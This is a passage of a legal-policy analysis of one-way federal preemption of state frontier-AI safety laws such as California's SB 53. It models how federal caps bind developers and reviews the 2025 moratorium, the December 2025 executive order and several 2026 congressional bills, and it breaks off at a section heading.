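# One-way preemption: federal law that blocks stricter state AI safety rules and leaves looser ones alone

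## How federal law can block stricter state rules and leave weaker ones alone

In the United States, Congress and the states can often regulate the same activity. When their rules conflict, federal law displaces state law, which lawyers call preemption. This follows from the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it even when their own state's laws conflict with it. Preemption occurs in almost every area of American regulation. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for lawmakers, lists drugs, banking, air travel, car safety and tobacco among the industries preemption affects.

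Arguments over preemption are usually about which level of government should decide. Supporters want one rule for a national market and trust the expertise of federal agencies, while opponents value state experiments and the lawsuits through which injured people get compensation. In AI policy, the dispute is also about the direction in which states may change their rules. Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed one-way preemption, which would stop states from adding duties on AI developers but leave them free to drop the duties they already impose. These proposals include few or no federal duties.

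The three state laws at stake are California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act, which followed, and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. All three cover developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They address catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that such a model contributes to mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. Most of the duties involve disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. Only Illinois requires a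 yearly outside audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models everywhere.

### How federal law displaces state law

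Congress can state in a statute which state laws it displaces, which is called express preemption. The federal pesticide statute, for example, forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The U.S. Supreme Court applied that clause in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and a Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer and had approved the label without a warning. The Court held, 7–2, that federal law preempted Durnell's claim, because a duty enforced through a jury verdict is a state "requirement" just as a statutory duty is, and this one would have added to the federal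 labelling requirements.

Small differences in the wording of a federal law can change which state rules it blocks. According to Adkins and colleagues, a clause that bars requirements "in addition to, or different than" federal ones displaces a state rule even where a firm could easily obey both. Such a clause blocked California's slaughterhouse rules. A clause that bars state laws "related to" a subject can reach further. The railroad safety statute is narrower, because it lets states regulate until a federal rule is "covering the subject matter", which the Supreme Court takes to mean that the federal rule must substantially subsume the subject. In a 1993 case about a collision at a level crossing, federal speed limits displaced the claim that the train had gone too fast, but the claim about inadequate warning devices survived. When a boating statute barred any state "law or regulation"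 that differed from federal rules, the Court read those words to cover only what legislatures and agencies enact, so injured boaters could still sue.

Federal law can also displace state law by implication, without such a clause. Field preemption occurs when Congress has taken over a whole subject. In 1941, the Court held that Pennsylvania could not require non-citizens to register with the state and carry a card, because Congress had already set up a complete federal registration system. That system excluded even state laws with the same aim. Impossibility preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws. The Court's example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on those with less than 8%, which together would ban every avocado.

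The most contested branch is obstacle preemption, which displaces a state law that interferes with Congress's goals. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had let carmakers choose among airbags and other passive restraints, partly to hold down costs and partly to let the public get used to airbags. The Court held that federal law preempted a lawsuit faulting Honda for leaving out a driver's airbag, because the suit would obstruct that plan. Eleven years later, it allowed a suit over the type of rear seatbelt in a Mazda. Federal rules had given carmakers a choice there too, but the Court found that preserving the choice was not a significant aim of the regulation. Such cases are hard to predict. Justice Thomas has called on the Court to abandon the doctrine and Justice Gorsuch has joined him, though as of 2023 theirs was a minority view. Members of Congress who want to be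 sure of blocking state AI rules therefore have good reason to write an express preemption clause.

One doctrine that favours the states is the presumption against preemption. Courts assume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". The Supreme Court relied on the presumption in 2009 when it let a patient's claim over a drug label go forward. But it has decided many preemption cases without mentioning it, and a 2016 opinion suggested that it does not apply where the statute has an express preemption clause. Lower courts have disagreed about that ever since, so states could not count on the presumption if Congress expressly barred their AI rules.

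The other device is the savings clause, a provision that lists the state laws a federal statute does not preempt. The federal statute on electronic payments, for instance, preserves any state law that gives consumers greater protection. Savings clauses do not always protect state law from preemption. The car safety statute in *Geier* had one, which provided that meeting federal standards does not exempt anyone from common law liability. The Court agreed that this clause kept the lawsuit outside the statute's express bar, but still found it preempted by implication.

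### Floors, ceilings and a small model

Under floor preemption, federal law overrides state rules that are weaker than the federal standard but allows stricter ones. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organization, gives the Clean Water Act's pollution standards as an example. Under ceiling preemption, state rules may not be stricter than the federal standard. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, prefers to call a ceiling a "unitary federal choice" because it shuts out every other regulator. A uniform standard is both a floor and a ceiling, so state rules may be neither weaker nor stricter. In car safety, for example, a state may keep its own standard for an aspect of performance that federal rules address only if the two standards are identical.

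A moratorium bars state rules for a set period without replacing them with federal duties. The best-known AI example is section 43201(c) of the 2025 budget bill, which would have blocked state and local AI regulation for ten years. The Senate struck it on July 1, 2025, and *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls this a clear rejection.

A little arithmetic makes it easier to compare these arrangements. Let *f* be the duty that federal law puts on a firm, *s* the duty that state law puts on it, and *c* the cap that federal law sets on state duties, all on one scale where a higher number is stricter. The duty that actually binds the firm is

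max(*f*, min(*s*, *c*)).

The inner part, min(*s*, *c*), is the state duty *s*, reduced to the cap *c* if it is higher. The firm must meet the greater of that and the federal duty. For a company that sells one product nationwide, *s* is in practice the duty in the strictest state where it does business.

| Arrangement | *f* | *s* | *c* | Binding duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 2 | 5 | no cap | 5 |
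| Uniform standard | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Ceiling above the federal duty | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Moratorium | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total bar on state rules, strict federal duty | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The last two rows have the same cap, and in both, federal law preempts every state duty on the subject. The firm then has no duty under the moratorium, but it has the same duty as before under the strict federal rule.

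More generally, without a cap the firm would face max(*f*, *s*). The cap therefore lowers its duty by max(0, *s* − max(*f*, *c*)), the amount by which the state duty exceeds both the federal duty and the cap. The loss is 3 for the uniform standard in the table and 5 for the moratorium. It is zero whenever *f* is at least as large as *s*, no matter how broadly federal law preempts state rules. California and Illinois rely on this when they preempt their own cities. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, includes a section that overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Both states have put their own duties on the same developers.

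### Why the bar usually runs one way

By the definition above, the pesticide clause in *Durnell* is also one-way preemption. It stops states from adding a warning and has no effect on states that don't require one. Most preemption clauses work this way because a lax state rule doesn't interfere with a federal standard. A firm that meets the federal standard has already done more than the state requires. If the state in the table cuts its duty from 5 to 1, the binding duty falls to 2 under the floor and stays at 2 under the uniform standard. So a clause that bars only added duties lowers protection only where no equal federal duty binds the firm. The AI moratorium differs from the pesticide clause because its federal duty in the table is zero.

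Another reason is that the Constitution lets Congress regulate people and companies but not give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), which arose because New Jersey had repealed parts of its ban on sports betting, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize such betting. A federal law that ordered California to keep SB 53 would presumably fail for the same reason. To set a minimum that no state can undercut, Congress has to impose the duty on developers directly.

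*Murphy* also bears on a puzzle about moratoriums. The Supremacy Clause overrides state laws "to the Contrary", and The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) concludes from this that preemption by definition rests on conflict with federal law. Without federal rules on AI safety, it is not obvious what a state rule would conflict with. Adkins and colleagues explain that, under *Murphy*, a valid preemption clause must confer a right on private parties or impose a restriction on them. The Court reads the airline statute's ban on state price rules as giving airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints. A moratorium would need a similar reading, under which developers have a federal right to build models free of state constraints. A new state duty would infringe that right, but repealing an existing duty would not.

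### What the model leaves out

The formula ranks every rule by strictness, but rules also differ in kind. Neither of the two avocado laws is stricter than the other, and an audit is no stricter or weaker than an incident report because they serve different purposes. In *Durnell*, the cap applies to labels but not to sale or use. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in a footnote that a state that may not add a word to a pesticide's label may still ban the pesticide.

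The sensible fix is to apply the formula separately to each subject. A federal law might, for example, require incident reports as demanding as those of Illinois, require no audits, and bar all state rules on frontier models. On incident reporting, the loss would be zero. On audits, *f* and *c* would both be 0, and the entire Illinois duty would disappear. A strong reporting duty does not replace a missing audit, so averaging the two results could make the law look like a moderate compromise when it isn't.

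Enforcement also does not fit on a scale from looser to stricter rules. The Court has read two "in addition to, or different than" clauses to leave in place state duties that match the federal ones, and has allowed states to add their own remedies. A state can let injured people sue for damages over a breach that federal law would punish only with a fine, and a firm might well take the duty more seriously as a result.

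The formula also assumes that courts reduce a stricter state rule to the cap, but they may strike down the whole rule. With a federal duty of 2, a state duty of 5 and a cap of 4, the table gives a binding duty of 4. If a court strikes down the whole state rule, the firm faces only the federal duty of 2 until the state legislature passes a milder rule. Under a uniform standard or a moratorium, both methods give the same result.

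Finally, the numbers measure how much the law demands, which is only a rough guide to how safe people are. If the EPA is right about Roundup, the cancer warning would have added a duty without protecting anyone. Calling a higher number "more protection" assumes that the stricter rule does some good, which people who favour a national limit on AI rules often doubt.

### Three sources of asymmetry, and the ratchet

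A federal bar can end up tilted against protection in three ways, which are worth keeping apart because they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the wording of a federal law favors looser state rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that the 2025 moratorium would have restricted state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI and allowed those seen as "facilitating" it. This kind of preference is visible in the text, and Congress can narrow it by barring fewer state laws.

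Sometimes a preemption clause is worded in the ordinary way, but no federal duty replaces the state rules it blocks. In 1978 Congress largely deregulated domestic air travel and, to keep states from undoing this, barred them from enacting laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". The Court later used the clause to block a state's guidelines for advertising fares. Congress deliberately left fares without a federal rule because it wanted competition to set them, and state price rules would have interfered. The statute shows that combining deregulation with a bar on state rules is familiar in law. It is weaker support for doing the same with catastrophic risk, where someone would first have to explain what would keep developers careful in place of competition.

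The tilt can also appear years after enactment, when federal regulators relax a duty but the cap remains in force. Suppose a uniform standard begins with *f* and *c* both at 4 and a state duty of 5, so the firm faces 4. If the agency then cuts its standard to 1, the cap falls to 1 because it is tied to that standard, and so does the firm's duty. The state rule may still be in the statute book at 5, but it has no effect. Under a floor, the firm would have faced 5 after the same federal cut. This can happen without anyone amending the preemption clause, so it is the easiest of the three to miss when a bill is up for a vote.

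The Federal Communications Commission tried something similar in 2018. It repealed its net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, and in the same order barred states from imposing any rule that it "has repealed or decided to refrain from imposing". A federal appeals court threw out the blanket bar in 2019, reasoning that an agency that disclaims the power to regulate a subject cannot use that power to keep the states out. LegiSource's *Federal Law as Law of the Land*, an explainer from the Colorado legislature's legal staff, was therefore wrong to conclude that the order made state net neutrality laws futile. The ruling constrains agencies more than it constrains Congress, which has its own power to regulate interstate commerce.

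A ratchet is a legal arrangement under which protection can move in only one direction. A federal clause that forbids new state duties but leaves existing ones in force is the purest case. A state with a duty of 5 may cut it to 3. If the legislature changes its mind after an accident, the clause forbids it from going back to 5, because that counts as adding a duty. In the model, *c* is always the lowest level the state has dropped to so far, so one lenient legislature can bind all later ones for as long as the clause lasts.

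Clauses that also forbid states to enforce their existing rules skip these steps, and the binding duty goes straight to *f*. After that, the binding duty changes only when the federal government changes its own. The federal government can raise its duty as well as lower it, so the cap is not legally a ratchet. It becomes one in practice if federal regulators find it easier to relax a rule than to tighten one, or if Congress blocks the states and never imposes a duty of its own. A sunset, a date on which the bar expires unless Congress renews it, limits how long that can go on but has no effect before that date.

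## What the federal AI bills and orders of 2025 and 2026 would stop states from doing

As of early December 2026, no federal statute stops the states from regulating AI safety. Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to pass one, and the wording has changed considerably between attempts. Four state measures, two real and two hypothetical, make the changes easier to follow.

The first is Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025. It restrains the state's own government. Officials who restrict the lawful use of computing resources must show that the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, roughly the test courts apply to limits on political speech. Laws like this are called "right to compute" laws. Montana's also regulates AI in one small way, by requiring anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management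 policy.

The second case is California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The third is a hypothetical state law that requires a developer to test each frontier model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The last, also hypothetical, is a state's repeal of its own frontier safety law.

### The moratorium of 2025

The House of Representatives passed its budget bill, H.R. 1, on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. For ten years, section 43201(c) would have forbidden states and their local governments to enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems included software that scores or ranks people to guide a decision about them, so the ban would have reached well beyond frontier models. A state could still have passed an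 AI safety law, but could not have enforced it until the ten years ended.

The clause's exceptions favored looser rules. States could have kept enforcing laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal impediments to AI or make it easier to deploy, but there was no matching exception for laws meant to make AI safer. States could also have applied their general laws, provided those laws treated AI like other software that does the same job. Another exception covered provisions that carry a criminal penalty, so a state could have kept a safety duty in force by making its breach a crime. California's legislature did not do this in SB 53, which relies on civil fines.

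The exception for helpful laws probably had less legal effect than its wording suggests. Montana's act mainly regulates Montana's officials, and it is doubtful that the bar would have covered that part anyway, while a repeal leaves nothing to enforce. The exception removed any doubt about such laws. Congress offered nothing to replace the state duties it would have suspended. The rest of section 43201 gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with AI.

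A budget bill can pass the Senate by simple majority only if its provisions affect spending or revenue, and this text, a plain bar on state laws, did neither. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on $500 million of new broadband money. States that took the money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. On paper, states could avoid the moratorium by declining the money, but opponents said the drafting also put at risk their shares of an existing $42.45 billion broadband programme, which would have made it hard to refuse.

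Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. The compromise shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child safety, sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name or likeness. But even these laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and it was far from clear how much of them would have survived that condition. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day after it became public. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

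Hung's description of this vote as a clear rejection is fair for the moratorium, but the vote is weaker evidence about senators' views on preemption in general. The compromise had collapsed before the vote, and even Cruz voted to strike his own provision. Senators also had no bill before them that combined a bar on state rules with federal duties. House Republican leaders tried again that autumn, this time by seeking to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and gave up in early December.

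### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order could not itself block state AI laws, although headlines at the time often described it that way. A president's instructions to his own officials are not among the federal laws that the Supremacy Clause puts above state law. Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only with powers Congress has given them. The order could, however, tell officials to look for other ways to pressure the states.

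One of these was litigation, for which the order gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order's first suggested argument was that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument has been difficult to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from October 2026, treats the court fight over that law as the test case.

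The order's First Amendment argument is more dangerous for SB 53. The order directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that violate the amendment by compelling developers to disclose information, and most of SB 53's duties involve disclosure. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech. California would have a decent answer, because a safety framework is very different from an opinion about hate speech, and companies routinely have to publish facts about their products. But the argument doesn't depend on preemption, so a developer could make it even if Congress never passed anything.

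The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of the leftover broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws, and directed other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. The Supreme Court requires Congress to state such conditions clearly. Five months before the order, the Senate had voted almost unanimously against tying broadband money to state AI laws, which weakens the administration's case. Even a valid condition would leave a state's law in force, though the state would lose money by keeping it.

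The order also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. Under the 2019 net neutrality ruling, the commission would first have to show that Congress had given it power over AI developers.

The part of the order most likely to lead to preemption was its request for a legislative proposal. The White House released one on March 20, 2026. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, a law firm note, describes the proposal as a framework that sets out where Congress should and should not act across seven priorities. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would have Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their general laws, including those that protect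 children and consumers and prevent fraud, and their say over where data centres go and how their own agencies use AI.

The framework, however, left the states no role in regulating AI development, on the ground that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. A statute that followed this recommendation would block SB 53 and the imagined testing law. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the recommendation distinguishes between building a model and using one.

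### The June 2026 draft and its line at deployment

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, he finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with striking cybersecurity abilities, had motivated her to support the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was the resulting discussion draft, circulated for comment before any formal introduction.

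Under Section 121 of the draft, no state may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law or regulation "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. This would close a gap in the 2025 text by stopping states from passing such laws or keeping them on the books. "Development" covers what a developer does before deployment, including setting the goals of training, changing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and deciding whether the model meets the safety thresholds for release. "Deployment" begins when the developer makes the model available for others to use or copy.

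The draft preserves state laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, along with general laws and common law remedies. It would block the imagined testing law, because the draft's definition of development covers testing a model before release almost word for word.

It is less clear how much of SB 53 the draft would have blocked. Much of the law's safety framework concerns assessments before release, and the draft would have blocked those requirements. But if a released model escapes its developer's control and injures someone, both the event and the developer's duty to report it to California arise after deployment. On a plain reading, the draft would have left that reporting duty in force for released models while blocking it for models a company uses only internally. The sponsors are unlikely to have wanted this, since internal use is what a state would otherwise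 see least, and a national standard is supposed to avoid two parallel reporting systems for released models.

The sponsors' *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the three state frontier laws among those the draft would "federalize". It lists two other California laws under "preempt": AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, on marking AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would displace state law in both cases, but the federal replacements differ. Federal duties would cover much of the same ground as the frontier laws, and state attorneys general could help enforce them. For watermarking, the replacement would be voluntary standards.

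DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the federal draft's sections on transparency, outside verification and whistleblowers "borrow heavily" from the frontier AI laws of California and New York and from the similar Illinois bill.

The bar would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. DLA Piper notes that the federal sections on transparency and verification would have expired at the same time. If Congress then did nothing, developers would lose those federal duties and the states would regain the power to regulate. Any state laws not repealed in the meantime would probably become enforceable again, since preemption only suspends a statute. Trahan's office presented the sunset as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. The sunset also favored the states if Congress deadlocked, which preemption clauses usually don't do.

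Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

### The FRONTIER Act and the word "new"

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, as the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. Section 9 of U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the line between development and deployment. In its place the section lists three "covered subject areas" on which states may not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers:

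- disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, including test results;
- audits, assessments or certification by outsiders;
- reports of safety incidents to government.

The bill also puts federal duties on developers in each area. States keep their general laws and their rules for companies and people who use AI. They may also protect minors and decide what AI their own agencies buy. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, said the June draft had concerned her and praised the July bill's "narrower preemption".

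Whether it is narrower for SB 53 depends on what "new" means, which the bill does not define. If the word refers to time, the clause would stop states from adding obligations after the federal law takes effect, and the three existing state laws would stand. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill this way, as preempting states "from passing new laws" in the three areas. But "new" could instead refer to content. An obligation would then be new if it went beyond what federal law already requires, no matter when the state enacted it, and much of SB 53 would be at risk.

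Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office evidently has the wider effect in mind. Its *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. All three were already law when Obernolte introduced the bill.

The wording supports the opposite reading, though not decisively. In July the sponsors replaced June's "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" with "adopt or enforce" and added "new". A court could reasonably infer that they meant to spare existing laws. But "enforce" would ordinarily cover existing laws, and section 9 lacks the cutoff date that a drafter who wanted to protect older laws would normally include. A judge who goes by the wording might well leave in force the statutes that the sponsors' summary names as targets. One line giving a cutoff date or listing the displaced laws would fix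 this.

If "new" refers to time, section 9 would let states remove duties but not add or restore them. California could delete SB 53's incident-reporting requirement, for example, but a later legislature could not restore it or add an Illinois-style audit. If "new" refers to content, states would lose more at once, but the order in which they legislate would no longer matter. State duties that repeat federal ones might survive, because their content would not be new.

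Section 9 also has no expiration date. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, could not widen its coverage by regulation. The FRONTIER Act would let that official raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the federal duties.

The imagined testing law is more likely to survive here than under the June draft. Section 9 covers disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, so it doesn't appear to reach a requirement that developers run their own tests before release. The same may be true of the part of SB 53 that requires a developer to follow its safety framework, as distinct from publishing it. But requiring developers to show the state their test results would be a disclosure, and requiring an independent laboratory to run the tests would be an outside assessment. A state could therefore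 require testing but would have trouble checking whether it was done properly.

A developer might still argue that state testing duties obstruct the federal scheme, as Honda argued about airbags in *Geier*. The bill makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the "exclusive means" of halting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but that provision binds federal officials, including the President, and does not mention the states.

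### From the Senate drafts to the proposals of November 2026

Senator Blackburn, who sank the 2025 compromise, has since written her own preemption proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to her office's summary, it would require large developers to write protocols for catastrophic risk and publish transparency reports, and it would preempt state rules on how frontier developers manage that risk. So her objection in 2025 cannot have been to preemption itself. When Manatt reviewed the bill, she had not formally introduced it. Manatt thought it unlikely to advance in its current form but said many of its ideas could reappear in narrower bills. Biometric Update reports that Senate Republicans more broadly have pressed for a national framework that displaces state law.

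Whitford (2026), in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, reported on September 1 that Trahan was urging the Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the FRONTIER Act. She called existing federal governance of AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt". LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*, listed the bill, now H.R. 9925, as pending before that committee. In mid-September, Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported that dozens of AI bills were before the two chambers. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

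Then, on November 19, three House members proposed the reverse of a moratorium. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Her Republican co-author, Celeste Maloy, stressed that it left room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards. Maloy's support shows that backing for state authority over AI does not come only from Democratic states with strict laws to defend.

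The three members have published an outline but not yet the bill text. Despite the label "floor," a court could still find that a stricter state rule obstructs the federal scheme, as in *Geier*, unless the bill includes a savings clause that also rules out implied preemption.

On the same day, Trahan summarized an updated FRONTIER Act in a release carried by Targeted News Service and promised the full text later. Congress may therefore debate a version that differs from the July wording.

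Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors of all these proposals will have to reintroduce them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith, Klaassen and Klonick (2026) report that Democrats are set to hold both chambers from January. They expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections but see a possible opening for a federal standard and tougher oversight. A Democratic majority makes a bare moratorium less likely but doesn't guarantee a floor, since Trump can veto one and an override would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

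### The four state measures under each proposal

The table applies each proposal as worded, or as its sponsors have summarised it where they have not published a clause.

| Federal proposal | Montana's Right to Compute Act | California's SB 53 | State duty to test before release | Repeal of a state safety law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Stands, except probably the infrastructure duty | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for ten years, unless a breach is a crime | Allowed |
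| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Main part stands | Unenforceable for five years if California takes the money | Unenforceable for five years in states that take the money | Allowed |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Stands | Stands unless a court strikes it down | Stands unless a court strikes it down | Allowed |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, 2026 draft | Stands | Blocked on managing catastrophic risk | Blocked for frontier developers | Allowed |
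| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Stands | Largely blocked for three years; some incident reports may survive | Blocked for three years | Allowed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Stands | Stands if "new" refers to time; largely blocked if it refers to content | Stands if the developer runs the tests and need not disclose the results | Allowed, but the state may be unable to reverse it |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 outline | Stands | Stands where it is stricter than federal law | Stands | Allowed, but the federal minimum still applies |

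The main provision of Montana's act would survive all of these measures because it places duties on officials rather than developers. The act's infrastructure duty would probably have failed under the 2025 moratorium because it applies specifically to AI. The 2026 House bills would leave that duty alone, since it falls on companies that use AI, not those that build it. But the act cannot override federal law. If Congress imposed the duties in the FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI Act, developers in Montana would have to meet them despite the state's right to compute.

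A repeal would have very different effects from one row to the next, although the last column looks uniform. Under the House moratorium, it would change little in practice for ten years, because the state could not enforce its law anyway and developers had no federal duty in its place. Under the executive order, it would remove a working safety law and might also make the state eligible again for federal grants. Of the proposals in the table, only the SAFE AI outline proposes both a federal minimum after a repeal and the freedom to restore the stricter state law later.

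## The case for one national limit on state AI rules

Most of the federal proposals would stop states from going further than Congress, and their backers consider that the main appeal. In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI instead of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Supporters of preemption broadly agree, but they disagree about whether "one standard" means a federal rule that developers must meet or just an end to state rules.

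### Who wants a federal standard, and who wants only a bar

Backers of the 2025 moratorium wanted to bar state AI rules. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee published their endorsements in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Club for Growth, which campaigns for low taxes and light regulation, wrote that California and Colorado "shouldn't regulate AI to death". The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, urged senators to keep the moratorium's full ten years. *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, from the advocacy group Digital Liberty, compares the moratorium to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, the 1998 law that kept states from taxing internet access. But unlike giving up a tax, which reduces a state's revenue, giving up a safety rule may make the state less safe.

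Cruz has stayed close to this position. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) describes the five-part plan he released that September, two months after his moratorium failed. In his opening statement, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Sen. Cruz*, he promised to prevent a patchwork that included "often-conflicting state AI regulations". The bill he introduced the same day would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from existing federal rules, provided they manage risks to health and consumers. According to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*, he also said the moratorium was "not at all dead".

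The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and says Congress should not create any new federal rulemaking body. It recommends some real duties to protect children, such as age checks. On frontier models, it recommends only that security agencies have the expertise to understand them and make plans with developers to address any concerns. For catastrophic risk, the proposal therefore comes close to blocking state rules without setting federal ones. The technology industry liked the combination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

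Obernolte and Trahan's joint op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, calls for "a clear national approach", and their FRONTIER Act combines federal duties with a bar on state rules. Senate negotiators have considered going further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would override state AI laws, give developers a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

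Developers and investors are divided too. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI bills in return for voluntary cooperation with federal agencies. By June 2026 it had moved towards a national standard. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* urges Congress to build on the California, New York and Illinois laws. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reports that the company calls this approach "reverse federalism". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants Congress to regulate how models are built and leave states to police harmful uses within their borders. Some industry groups evidently want more than uniformity, since they opposed the national standard that Obernolte and Trahan offered in June 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes.

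### One model for the whole country

The central argument is that a large state like California can end up setting AI rules for the whole country. A developer trains a model once and sells the same model in every state. If California requires a change to the training, the developer can't easily make that change for Californians alone, and California has too many customers to give up.

An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, contrasts this with California's pork law. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard for sale there and the rest more cheaply for sale elsewhere, but "segmentation is not possible for AI training". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also treats model development and computing power as interstate matters but allows states some role within their borders.

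This argument is persuasive for rules on training but less persuasive for the state laws now in force, which mostly require developers to publish and report information. A company can file an incident report in Sacramento without changing the model it sells in Texas. The Illinois audit falls in between, because the auditor examines a developer's practices for a model that people use everywhere, but the audit does not itself dictate how the developer trains it.

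### Why a bar on stricter rules only

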